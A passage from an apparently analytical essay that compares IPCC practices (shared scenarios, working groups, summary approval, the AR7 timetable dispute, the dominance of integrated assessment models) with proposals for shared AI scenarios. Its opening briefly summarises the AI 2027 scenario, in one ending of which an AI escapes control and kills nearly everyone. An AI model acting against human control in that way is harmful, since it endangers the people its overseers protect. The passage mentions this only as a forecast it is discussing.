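*AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research while competing with China. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In one of its two endings, the company continues the race and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* is the only one of the three sets that includes a structural cause of harm, since competitive pressure drives the decisions. But it covers a handful of people in two countries and hardly deals with how AI spreads through ordinary workplaces, courts or schools.

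The team behind AI 2027 soon had to revise the scenario's dates. Their new forecasting model, published in December 2025, put the full automation of programming several years later than their earlier one. As with RCP8.5, the scenario became better known than the uncertainty behind it. Many readers had taken 2027 as a firm prediction, although several team members had thought a later date was about as likely.

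The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) is more cautious. It describes four possible courses for AI abilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its present pace or accelerates. These are the closest thing so far to a set of forcing levels, because they cover what AI may be able to do but not the effects. The report has no equivalent of the SSPs, so researchers who study the effects have to make their own assumptions about society for each course.

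An earlier British set has the opposite strengths. In 2023 the Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 that differ in what AI can do, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. They suit workshops with officials, but they include no figures for wages, tax revenue or computing power that an economist could put into a model.

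| Set | How it describes AI progress | What society looks like | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Share of tasks machines can do | Workers and owners of capital | Politics and AI that misbehaves |
| *AI 2027* | Speed of AI research | Two rival states, one leading company | Most countries and workplaces |
| OECD | Level of ability by 2030 | Left open | Social consequences |
| British government | Words, without a scale | Five detailed situations | Numbers |

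The four scenario sets don't share a measure of AI progress. GATE, for example, uses effective compute. A labour economist who wants to know whether the OECD's accelerating course corresponds to the five-year scenario of Korinek and Suh has to guess. Technical researchers, economists and political scientists show little sign of studying the same AI scenarios, as climate groups do when they all run SSP2-4.5. Economists discuss the economic scenarios, while safety researchers discuss *AI 2027*.

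### What a shared AI set would have to specify

The groups would first need a common measure. The most promising candidate is the share of tasks that AI can do at a given cost in a given year, because GATE already calculates it and labour economists use something close to it. Someone would have to list the tasks and test AI systems on them every year. Without those tests, each group would define the share for itself.

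Shared AI scenarios will need more than one measure. Climate modellers can ignore who emitted a tonne of carbon dioxide, but political scientists studying AI need to know who controls it. Half of all work might depend on systems that one company runs from its own data centres, or on free models that anyone can run. The share of tasks is the same in both cases, but the company in the first case has far more power over governments. The scenarios would have to specify at least how many organisations control the leading systems, and in which countries. Researchers who also want to study accidents need to know how reliably the systems follow instructions.

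The second half would be a few storylines about society, with numbers for wages, taxes, public payments, and the people armies and police forces need. The earlier tax example shows why these storylines are needed. AI raises output to 150 units and reduces the share of wages to 30 per cent, so wages are 45 and profits 105. Wages are taxed at 30 per cent in both of the following storylines. In the first, countries agree to tax profits at 40 per cent, and the government collects 55.5 units, 24 per cent of it from wages. In the second, countries compete for AI companies and the tax on profits falls to 10 per cent. The government then collects 24 units, less than before AI, and 56 per cent of it comes from wages.

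The same AI progress leads to a rich state that hardly depends on its workers in the first society, and to a poor state that still depends on them in the second. Kulveit and colleagues would worry that officials in the first might stop listening to citizens and that companies in the second might become stronger than the state, and a scenario that describes only AI would show neither danger.

The writers would also have to decide what to leave out. SSPs contain no new climate policies, so that researchers can compare a world with a carbon tax to the same world without one. AI storylines would have to omit new AI laws for the same reason. Double counting is a bigger problem. Demographers and economists could write the SSPs as if the climate did no damage. But AI already affects investment and jobs, so a forecast of wages "without AI" can't just continue today's trends. Each storyline would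 have to state how much of AI's effect it already includes. Otherwise a labour economist might subtract the same lost jobs twice.

The writers would also need to say how likely each scenario is, or which ones they consider barely plausible. The history of RCP8.5 suggests that if they don't, readers will choose a favourite and treat it as the forecast. They would also have to date each version and replace it often. Five years passed between the IAM work and the last climate runs in CMIP6. An AI scenario that old would begin before ChatGPT, so political scientists would be studying the consequences of systems that nobody uses any more. Yearly updates would help, but a historian or a sociologist may need longer than a year to study a single scenario. The writers could update the numbers for AI every year and keep the social storylines the same for several years, but only if the two are separate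 from the start.

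## How the IPCC divides work among three groups and recombines it

Shared scenarios let separate research groups start from the same assumptions about the future, but someone still has to read the thousands of resulting papers and judge what they show together. In climate research, the IPCC does this. Its members are governments, its authors are mostly academics, and a full assessment cycle takes six to eight years. Each of its three working groups writes a long report, and a smaller team then combines the findings in a Synthesis Report.

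### One cycle from start to finish

The sixth cycle began in October 2015, when governments elected a new chair, and ended in March 2023. Experts met in 2017 to plan the three reports, and governments then approved an outline for each, listing its chapters and the topics they should cover. Governments bargain hard over the outlines because authors have less reason to write about a topic that isn't listed. The meeting that agreed the outlines for the seventh cycle, in early 2025, ended more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines no decision on delivery timeline*.

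Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. In 2018 the IPCC chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees, and by the end the three reports had 782 authors. The authors are volunteers. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal explains that their own governments usually pay for their travel, and that the IPCC supports those from developing countries.

Each chapter team then assesses the published papers on its subject and writes a draft, which outside experts comment on. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, which comes with a draft Summary for Policymakers. The team must answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check the answers.

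| Sixth cycle | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
| Authors | 234 | 270 | 278 |
| Works cited | 14,000 | 34,000 | 18,000 |
| Review comments | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 |
| Approval | August 2021 | February 2022 | April 2022 |

That makes nearly 200,000 comments, or about 255 for each author.

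A working group's report can run to 3,000 pages, so most officials read only the summary, which governments approve line by line. Delegates and authors spend a week or two going through the draft on a screen. Any delegation can object to a sentence. The authors check whether the proposed wording fits the chapters behind it, and the chair moves on only when nobody objects. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without debating their text, so the authors share control only of the summary.

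For *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors. They argue that getting every government to agree on the state of knowledge is a bigger achievement than the survey itself. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty talks. But delegates can also remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they cut the Working Group III summary's charts of emissions by country income group, though the report's chapters kept the information.

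Authors from all three groups write the Synthesis Report from the findings of the cycle's other reports. Governments approve its summary line by line and its longer text section by section. They last did so in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023.

### How the remits changed

The IPCC has had three working groups from the start, but it redrew the boundaries between them twice in the 1990s.

| Reports | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
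|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Physical science | Impacts | Policy responses |
| 1995 | Physical science | Impacts, and technical options for adapting and cutting emissions | Economic and social questions |
| 2001 onwards | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |

In 1990, government officials did much of the work in the IPCC's group on policy responses. At the end of that year, the United Nations set up a separate committee to negotiate a climate treaty, which left the group with less to do. In 1992 the IPCC turned it into a group on economics. In 1997 the IPCC reorganised its groups around problems instead of disciplines, so the economics of climate damage went to Working Group II and the economics of cutting emissions to Working Group III.

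Only the physical science group has always had the same remit. Physicists need little from economists except a path of emissions, so their subject is easy to separate from the others. Economics is harder to place because it concerns both the harm from warming and the cost of preventing it. Economists had their own group only for the 1995 report, which led to one of the worst disputes in the IPCC's history.

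### The price of a life

One chapter of that report estimated what a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the world. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, led the team, which included Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol. To put a money value on deaths from causes such as heat and storms, the studies they assessed used the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people pay for safety. If 10,000 people will each pay $150 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they will pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. People with a tenth of the income might pay only $15 each, which gives a value of $150,000.

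The figures behind the chapter valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in the poorest countries at between $100,000 and $150,000. The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, publicised them while the chapter was still a draft. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments to reject the method. In July 1995 governments met in Geneva to approve the Working Group III summary, but developing countries would not accept the passage on damages, and the meeting ended without an agreed text.

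Pearce refused to rewrite the chapter. He argued that it reported the published research accurately, and described the row as one between scientific and political correctness. The chapter gave a best estimate of total damage of 1.5 to 2 per cent of world GDP, but in the summary, which governments finished in Montreal in October, they wrote "a few per cent". They added that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or how to add them up across countries, and that money values should not obscure the human consequences. The IPCC published both texts in one volume, and Pearce and some of his co-authors distanced themselves from the summary.

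What people pay for their own safety is a reasonable guide to some decisions. A poor country that spent $1.5 million to prevent one death could probably have saved many more people by spending it on vaccines. But Pearce's chapter was about harm that some people do to others. Rich countries had produced most of the emissions, and a Bangladeshi farmer's small budget for safety does not show how much danger other people have the right to put that farmer in. The low values also reduced the estimate of total damage, which weakened the case for rich countries to cut their emissions.

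The choice matters a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose warming kills 10,000 people a year in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones, and that one person in five lives in a rich country.

| How the economist values a death | Rich countries | Poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each country's income ($1.5 million or $150,000) | $15 billion | $13.5 billion | $28.5 billion |
| World average for everyone ($420,000) | $4.2 billion | $37.8 billion | $42 billion |
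| Rich-country value for everyone ($1.5 million) | $15 billion | $135 billion | $150 billion |

When deaths are valued by income, 90 per cent of them account for less than half of the damage. Valuing every death equally corrects this, but the total still depends on the value used. It is more than three times as high at the rich-country value as at the world average.

Economists already had a way to handle differences in income, because they use η in the discount rate to compare generations. An economist can also use it to compare people alive today, by multiplying each loss in a poor country by

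(rich income / poor income)^η

With a tenfold gap in income, Stern's η of 1 multiplies the $150,000 by 10 to give $1.5 million, so deaths in rich and poor countries count the same. Nordhaus's η of 2 multiplies it by 100 to give $15 million, so a death in a poor country counts ten times as much as one in a rich country. Adding up the dollars unweighted, as in the figures behind the chapter, is the same as setting η to zero, which few economists would do when comparing generations. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce themselves calculated weighted estimates in a 1997 paper.

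Pearce was right that an assessment should report the research accurately, but the research already contained an ethical choice. Governments were entitled to object to that choice, but their summary didn't replace it with another. They kept a rough total and rejected the method that had produced it. A better summary would have given the total under several explicit values, as Barrage and Nordhaus now do with discount rates. A model of AI that put a price on the loss of political influence would have the same problem. If the price were what citizens would pay to keep their influence, the losses of the poor would appear smallest because the poor can pay least.

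### What joins the groups

A common vocabulary for uncertainty links the groups, as the shared scenarios do. Since the 2001 report, IPCC authors have followed written guidance, which the IPCC has revised several times. They state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, so "very likely" means at least 90 per cent and "likely" at least 66 per cent.

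Physicists can often estimate a probability. In 2021 Working Group I judged that the climate sensitivity was likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C. Working Group III has to rely mostly on confidence, because nobody can give a well-founded probability that governments will adopt a carbon tax. It does attach percentages to emissions paths, for example describing one as limiting warming to 2°C with a probability above 67 per cent. That figure covers only how the climate would respond if people followed the path, but a reader could easily take it for the chance that the world will stay below 2°C.

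The IPCC also uses a common definition of risk, which combines a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. A heatwave harms nobody in an empty desert, but in a city it kills more people if many are old and few have cooling. Working Group I can assess the heatwaves, and Working Group II studies the city and its people. For the sixth cycle, the IPCC extended the definition to risks from responses to climate change, such as energy crops that take land from food crops. This brought Working Group III's work into the same framework.

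The strongest link between the groups is the calculation of warming from emissions scenarios. For the sixth assessment cycle, modelling teams submitted more than 3,000 scenarios to Working Group III. About 1,200 had enough detail for the group to run them through small climate models adjusted to match Working Group I's findings. The group then sorted these scenarios by the resulting warming. If Working Group I had found a higher climate sensitivity, some scenarios would have moved into a hotter category. This works because Working Group I can give Working Group III a model that calculates temperature from emissions.

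Authors from different groups sometimes write together. In 2018, 91 authors from all three groups produced a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Governments had asked for it when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The report covered the physical effects of an extra half degree, the harm this would do, and the emissions cuts that could prevent it. The main reports of the sixth cycle also contain boxes that two or more groups wrote jointly.

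### Cost in one report, damage in another

One of these boxes, on the economic damage from climate change, shows how weak the link between groups can be. The 2022 Working Group III report found that holding warming to 2°C would leave world GDP in 2050 between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent lower than it would be without further climate policy. In a world economy of $200 trillion, that is $2.6 to $5.4 trillion a year. The estimate leaves out the damage that emissions cuts would prevent, which Working Group II covers. The joint box, in the Working Group II report, reviewed estimates of the damage and concluded that their methods differed too much to give a reliable range.

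A finance minister who wants to compare the costs and benefits of acting can therefore find a figure for the cost but none for the benefit. The Working Group III report does state, with medium confidence, that the benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceed the costs in most of the studies it assessed. That is useful, but the minister can't check the calculation or see how the result changes with the discount rate.

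DICE does this subtraction, but only by relying on its weakly supported damage function. The joint box at least states that the evidence doesn't support a single figure, but that leaves the cost as the only number for a headline.

The timetable adds to the difficulty, because the groups write at almost the same time and one group often has to work from another's drafts. By the time a Synthesis Report brings the findings together, the groups can no longer fill the gaps between their reports.

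### Keeping physics apart

The main argument for separate groups is that a dispute about values in one doesn't have to spread to the others. In November 1995, a few months after the Geneva meeting broke down, governments met in Madrid and approved the Working Group I summary, which found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. If a single group had written one summary for the whole report, the governments that objected to the value-of-life figures could have held up this finding as well.

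However, the physics was also disputed. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought the wording in Madrid. Afterwards Benjamin Santer, who led the chapter behind the finding, revised the chapter to match the summary, as the meeting had asked, and critics accused him of tampering with the science. Pearce had left his chapter unchanged and ended up with a summary that contradicted it, and he was attacked too.

Separating the working groups can also hide mistakes. The 2007 Working Group II report said in one chapter that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound evidence. The IPCC admitted the error in 2010. The glacier specialists in Working Group I had not made the claim, so the mistake did not undermine their report. But one of them, Georg Kaser, said he had warned colleagues about it in 2006. If glacier specialists had written or formally checked the Himalayan passage, they would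 probably have removed the claim.

For *Inside the IPCC* (2024), O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve authors' meetings and conducted more than 200 interviews over the sixth assessment cycle. They were the first researchers the IPCC allowed to observe such meetings. Most Working Group I authors are physical scientists. Working Group II mixes natural and social scientists, and Working Group III consists mainly of engineers and quantitative social scientists. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that this division gives tasks to people with the right skills, but they object that it also assumes physical scientists define the problem and social scientists then add "the human element".

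O'Reilly and colleagues found that the boundary is less tidy in practice. How much greenhouse gas is safe depends on which losses people are willing to accept, so scientists cannot calculate a safe amount and leave politicians to decide only how to stay below it. The researchers also found that much of the work depends on informal contacts that cut across the official structure. The IPCC deliberately picks authors from different regions and disciplines, who work in different ways and reach agreement by arguing. How authors experience this depends partly on their gender, their seniority and whether they come from a rich or a poor country.

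Bremer and Wagner's interviewees described a different strain. They saw the IPCC as having two tasks, surveying the research and making governments understand its significance. The evidence has grown steadily stronger while political action has lagged, and some researchers outside the study have called for the IPCC to stop its assessments because they are futile. The nine interviewees, five of them from Working Group I, can't represent hundreds of authors, but the interviews show that some experienced contributors doubt whether another round of reports will change much.

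### Six meetings without a timetable

The seventh cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024 governments agreed to publish its Synthesis Report in 2029, according to *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer (Keating, 2026). They have still not agreed when the three working group reports should appear, after failing to do so at meetings in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, and for a sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

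The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The second one ends at a United Nations summit in late 2028. An IPCC cycle lasts about seven years, so even if the IPCC were always on time, its cycle and the stocktake would end together only once every 35 years. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, recounts that in 2017 governments considered addressing this mismatch by shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with updates halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The group they set up to choose could not agree.

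In Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven proposals to four.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical part of the stocktake, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science report would appear before then. Options 1 and 4 would still deliver all three reports before the summit, while option 3 would deliver two of them well after it. Governments disagree mainly about when to publish the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions, which bear more directly than the physical science report on what each country should do and pay.

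Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty" because islanders need the science to save lives. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) points out that without the reports, countries would plan their next steps with no agreed assessment of questions such as how far warming can be reversed.

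Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline leaves them less than three years. Saudi Arabia argues that reviews would overlap and that governments with few staff could not participate properly. India says it is concerned about the participation of scientists from developing countries. Russia considers the risks of waiting minimal, including the risk that authors drop out or the research they cite goes out of date.

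The workload argument has some force, but the least developed countries and small island states, which have the fewest officials to spare, prefer the faster schedule. The argument about independence is harder to settle. Saudi Arabia objects to a plan that follows the political priorities of a few countries, and India says that the IPCC's work is wider than any one review. The IPCC's rules require its reports to be relevant to policy and neutral about it. Timing the reports for the stocktake makes them more relevant, but publishing them afterwards also has political effects, since governments would set their next targets without them.

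Because the IPCC decides by consensus, countries that want a later publication date have an advantage. The chair, Jim Skea, said that publication by the end of 2028 would need a decision before the end of 2026. Each meeting that ends without a decision therefore makes the faster options less feasible, without anyone having to vote against them.

The dispute then spread to the budget. The timetable was missing from the provisional agenda for the Bangkok meeting in March 2026, so some members with limited resources stayed away and others had no authority to negotiate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the talks. Delegates added it on the first day, after objections. Saudi Arabia warned that putting off the question risked leaving the budget without approval, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*.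 In October governments failed to approve a budget, partly because some thought certain proposals favoured a particular timetable. Without an approved budget, the IPCC's staff are not allowed to spend even the money they already have.

Governments met online again at the start of December and agreed a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December. Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. The governments postponed the timetable talks again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", and said that the conditions were very difficult, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

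More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to join an online meeting. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten of them managed to take part. This supports the complaint about unequal participation, whether or not a later timetable is a good idea.

The dispute also shows that dividing the work gives only limited protection. Separate groups can keep an argument about economics out of the text on physics, but all three groups depend on the same budget and the same consensus. Vautard's physicists face difficult conditions because of a dispute mostly about the other two reports.

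### The United States steps back

On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC (Columbia Law School, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). The IPCC has no procedure for leaving. Any member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so a government leaves by no longer attending, paying or nominating authors.

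The United States had already started to pull back from the IPCC's work. In early 2025 it missed the meeting in Hangzhou, the first it had missed since 1988, and it missed the Lima meeting that October. NASA cancelled the contract for the staff who support Working Group III and abolished the post of its chief scientist, Kate Calvin, who co-chairs the group. The United States paid nothing in 2025. Over the IPCC's history it has given about $67 million, around 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017, but this time total contributions were already falling.

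American scientists are still taking part. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions among those writing the seventh set of reports, and universities and charities are raising money for their travel. The American government helped to negotiate the wording of every earlier summary, but it will have no part in the next negotiations unless it returns.

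## Which disciplines shaped the IPCC's conclusions

Physicists, engineers, economists and sociologists all write for the IPCC, but a discipline can fill several chapters and still hardly appear in the summary that governments read. Researchers who study the IPCC call this an epistemic hierarchy, in which some kinds of knowledge contribute more to the conclusions than others. *Disciplines* (Petersen, 2022) reports that the physical sciences usually rank highest, followed by biology, engineering and economics, and then by qualitative social science and the humanities.

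Petersen saw a similar ranking within physical science in January 2007, when he was a Dutch delegate at the meeting to approve the Working Group I summary. There, results from computer models counted for more than evidence from past climates. The models gave a maximum sea level rise of 59 centimetres by 2100, but that figure left out any faster melting in Greenland and Antarctica. The summary's authors also had evidence from researchers who reconstruct past climates that the sea had at times risen several metres in a century. Petersen wanted the authors to add their own judgement of how high the sea might rise, but they would say only that they could not give an upper limit. The IPCC first published a plausible upper figure, 2 metres, in 2021.

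### Counting the modellers

Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, set out to count how many of the 33,585 references in Working Group III's six reports on cutting emissions came from research using integrated assessment models (IAMs). Reference lists don't label papers by method, so they searched for IAM researchers by name. They took the most cited surnames in each report and kept anyone who had published at least one peer-reviewed paper using an IAM. They also listed 20 prominent IAMs and asked a leading researcher on each who had run it since 1990, or took the names from the model's documentation if nobody replied. This gave them 185 names in total. They used a program to find every reference with one of those surnames, then checked by hand for other people who shared a name.

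On average, 10.2 per cent of a report's references had an IAM researcher among the authors. Gusheva and colleagues estimate that IAM research makes up 1 to 5 per cent of the academic literature on cutting emissions, and conclude that the reports cite it three to eight times as often as that share would suggest.

The summaries contain 2,108 statements. The first two summaries cite no chapters, so the citation comparison covers only the four from 2001 onwards. When a statement cited two chapters, each received half the credit. Chapters in which IAM researchers wrote more than a fifth of the references made up 14.4 per cent of the reports but received 28.8 per cent of the summary citations. In the 2014 and 2022 reports, only one chapter exceeded that share, and it received 19 per cent of the citations.

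On average, twelve researchers had written or co-written more than half of the IAM research that an IPCC report cited, though that number rose steadily over time.

| Report | Researchers behind more than half of the IAM work cited | Share of them who were also authors of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 | 0% |
| 1995 | 5 | 60% |
| 2001 | 10 | 100% |
| 2007 | 13 | 92% |
| 2014 | 21 | 76% |
| 2022 | 23 | 83% |

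Most of the IAM researchers were men, and most worked on one of four models (GCAM, IMAGE, MESSAGE and REMIND). More than half were based in the United States, Germany or the Netherlands. In 2014 they held 21 of the 30 places on the list of most cited researchers.

The 2022 report cited more IAM papers than any earlier report, but other research grew faster. IAM researchers wrote over 10 per cent of the references in more than 60 per cent of the 2014 report's chapters, but in only 20 per cent of the 2022 report's chapters.

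### What the count leaves open

The estimate of three to eight times is probably too high, because the count from the reports includes every cited publication by the 185 people, whatever its subject, while the benchmark includes only papers that mention integrated assessment models (IAMs) in the title, keywords or abstract. Gusheva and colleagues acknowledge that counting all of a person's work overstates the total. They also expect to have missed some IAM researchers, which would make the count too low.

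The summary result is about chapters rather than findings. Up to four-fifths of the references in a "heavy" chapter may come from other researchers, and a summary statement that cites the chapter may depend on those researchers' work. The doubling suggests that model results get extra space in the summaries but does not measure how much. Gusheva and colleagues did not count any other field in the same way, so their data cannot show whether IAM research ranks above a field such as building engineering.

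The finding that a small group dominates is better supported, because the trend across the six reports looked the same whether the count included only the 15 most prominent modellers or all 185.

### Papers, citations and money

Earlier counts covered whole disciplines. *Gray Literature in the IPCC TAR* (Bjurström, 2010) analysed the 14,000 references in the three volumes of the 2001 report and found that 12 per cent belonged to the social sciences. Journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in the physical science volume but only 36 per cent in the volume on cutting emissions, which relied more on books and official reports. Bjurström later published a fuller analysis with Merritt Polk, and critics have often cited their work as evidence that the IPCC neglects social science.

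The 12 per cent share is low only if social scientists wrote more than 12 per cent of the relevant research. In *A topography of climate change research*, Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020) used a database of about 400,000 climate papers to compare the two shares. They divided each discipline's share of IPCC citations by its share of the papers, so a score of 1 means that the IPCC cites a discipline in proportion to its output. Social science scored below 1 in the 2001 report and 1.32 in the 2014 cycle, the highest of any discipline. Its share of citations in that cycle was therefore about a third larger than its share of papers. Engineering and agricultural science scored below 1. The share of papers on buildings was more than three times as large in the literature as in the IPCC's citations.

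Their database leaves out most books and official reports, where much social science appears, so the 1.32 is uncertain. Still, the result raises the question of why social scientists had written so little about climate change. Overland and Sovacool, in *The misallocation of climate research funding*, searched 4.3 million research grants from 333 funders for climate-related terms. From 1990 to 2018, the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, compared with $4.6 billion for the social sciences and humanities.

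| Measure | Social science's share |
|---|---|
| Climate research grants, 1990–2018 | 10% |
| Climate papers in Callaghan and colleagues' database | 10% |
| References in the IPCC's 2001 report | 12% |

The close match is partly luck, since the three counts define social science differently and cover different years. But it suggests that the IPCC passed on an imbalance that began with the funders. Overland and Sovacool count only competitive grants, not the basic funding that many universities receive. Their estimate for research on how to persuade societies to cut emissions is small but less clear. They put it at 5.21 per cent of climate funding and also at $393 million, which would be less than 1 per cent of their total.

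Geography and language also skew the evidence. Connors and Chavelli (2023) found in *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* that 99.95 per cent of the works cited in the 2021 physical science report were in English and three-quarters had an author in the United States or Britain.

### Why model results reach the summary

One explanation is that IAM teams produce results that others can combine. If ten teams report what it costs to hold warming to 2°C, an author can put the ten figures in one range. A study of why one village opposed a wind farm can't be combined that way with a study of why another welcomed one. Social scientists are partly responsible for this difficulty. Overland and Sovacool, who want more funding for social science, cite a review of 4,444 energy studies in which 29 per cent had no research design or method. Another review found 96 theories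 that researchers considered relevant to whether people accept a new technology.

Model results also suit the delegates who approve the summary, because global costs and emissions paths don't show what any particular government has done wrong. Petersen argues that the statements that survive are mostly uncontroversial ones with high confidence, which come more easily from disciplines that measure things than from those that interpret them. At the 2014 Berlin meeting, delegates cut a breakdown of emissions by country income group, which fits this explanation. Gusheva and colleagues suggest that chapter order also plays a part, because chapters heavy in IAM research tend to come early in the report and delegates spend more time on early chapters, which makes compromise more likely than deletion.

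The modellers also organised themselves well, as Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï describe in *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action*. From the 2007 report onwards, their consortium managed the scenario work. Critics say the database for the 2022 report used forms designed for IAMs, which made it harder for teams with other kinds of model to submit results. Petersen describes a cycle in which authors identify a gap in the research, fill it themselves and become more influential in the next report. The number of IAM papers rises sharply before each report.

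Many of the leading modellers helped write the reports that cited them, but this explains less of the models' influence than it seems to. Between 2014 and 2022 their presence among the authors rose from 76 to 83 per cent while their share of the references fell. The IPCC would also naturally choose researchers whom others already cite. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. The lack of comparable results from other disciplines probably matters most, because it would favour the models even if the delegates and authors were impartial.

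Gusheva and colleagues think the emphasis on IAMs may have affected policy. A carbon price is the only explicit policy in the models, which may have made it look indispensable. The models may also have drawn attention towards carbon removal through energy crops and away from changes in behaviour. Both effects are plausible, but counting references can't establish either.

### Putting society into the models

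Many modellers accept that their models contain too little about people. Trutnevyte, Hirt and colleagues, several of whom build IAMs, distinguish three ways to address this in *Societal Transformations in Models for Energy and Climate Policy* (2019). In bridging, modellers and social scientists work separately and discuss shared concepts. In iterating, social scientists write a storyline and modellers turn it into inputs, as they did with the SSPs. In merging, the social process becomes an equation inside the model.

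The best example of merging is the experience curve. Researchers studied many industries and found that a technology gets cheaper as people build more of it:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^(number of doublings in total capacity)

If r is 20 per cent, a solar panel that costs $100 now will cost $33 after total capacity has doubled five times. Without this equation, a cost-minimising model tends to delay solar purchases until panels are cheap. Adding it allows the model to show that buying expensive panels early makes later ones cheaper, so a subsidy may pay for itself. Trutnevyte and colleagues report that experience curves changed the models' results on which technologies to choose and how much emissions cuts cost.

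Experience curves worked because costs and capacity are easy to measure and researchers had decades of data on both. Some models also include the finding that people spend a fairly constant amount of time travelling, so they choose faster transport as they get richer. Politics is harder to model. Mathias, Debeljak and colleagues point out in *Grounding Social Foundations for Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* that IAMs with a single decision-maker for each region cannot represent the French "yellow vest" protests, which began over a fuel tax that fell most heavily on rural drivers, or the companies that lobbied against a 2009 American climate bill.

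A model with many different people can give very different results from a model with one average person. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters would accept a climate policy that costs them up to $50 a year, and the other 40 per cent would accept up to $425. The average is $200, so a model with one average household would approve a policy costing $150 a year, even though it would lose a referendum by 60 to 40.

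Agent-based models can represent this because they simulate many people or firms, each following its own rules. But they need so much computing and local data that they rarely cover more than one country. *The power of bridging decision scales* (Filatova, Akkerman and colleagues, 2025) proposes joining them to larger models and describes three cases.

| Models joined | Exchange of results | What researchers can study |
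|---|---|---|
| IAM and an agent-based model of households, firms and banks | One way, from the IAM | Effects of a carbon price on jobs, inflation and public debt |
| Model of trade between industries and an agent-based model of households | Both ways, every year | How households protect themselves from climate damage, and what this does to regional economies |
| IAM and an agent-based model of voters | Both ways, every five years | Which net zero pledges voters in 57 regions will support |

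In the third case, voters' incomes and their worries about climate change affect what their government offers in international talks. The resulting agreement changes emissions and the economy, which then affect the voters. The model thus includes a question from political science, whereas most IAMs assume that governments will carry out the cheapest plan.

Filatova and colleagues write that researchers often join models of water, land and air but rarely join models of human decisions. These models may rest on incompatible assumptions about how people behave, and errors in one model pass into the next. They argue for the method but report no new data, so their article offers no evidence that the voter model predicts how real voters behave. An equation for voters is also only as accurate as the surveys behind it, and a survey taken today may be a poor guide to opinions in 2050.

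### New chapters, same summary

The IPCC also gave other disciplines a larger role in the reports themselves. Philosophers helped write the 2014 report and found the working methods strange, partly because they were used to drawing on more than the last few years of research. The 2022 report had a chapter on demand and the social side of cutting emissions, and others on institutions and policy. The demand chapter produced one of the best-known findings in the summary, that changes in how people use energy, transport, buildings and food could cut emissions in those sectors by 40 to 70 per cent by 2050. The finding appeared in the summary as a global percentage, much like a result from an IAM.

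Gusheva and colleagues doubt that the IPCC's reforms caused most of the fall in the IAM share. They think it more likely fell because other research on cutting emissions grew faster. The chapter that relied most on IAM research still received about a fifth of the summary's citations, so the change was much larger in the full report than in the part that officials read.

Some researchers have proposed a fourth working group on history, culture and society. Petersen expects little from it, because governments want to control what the IPCC states about social behaviour. He would leave controversial subjects, such as how to design a climate treaty, to a separate body that governments don't run.

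### What an equation loses

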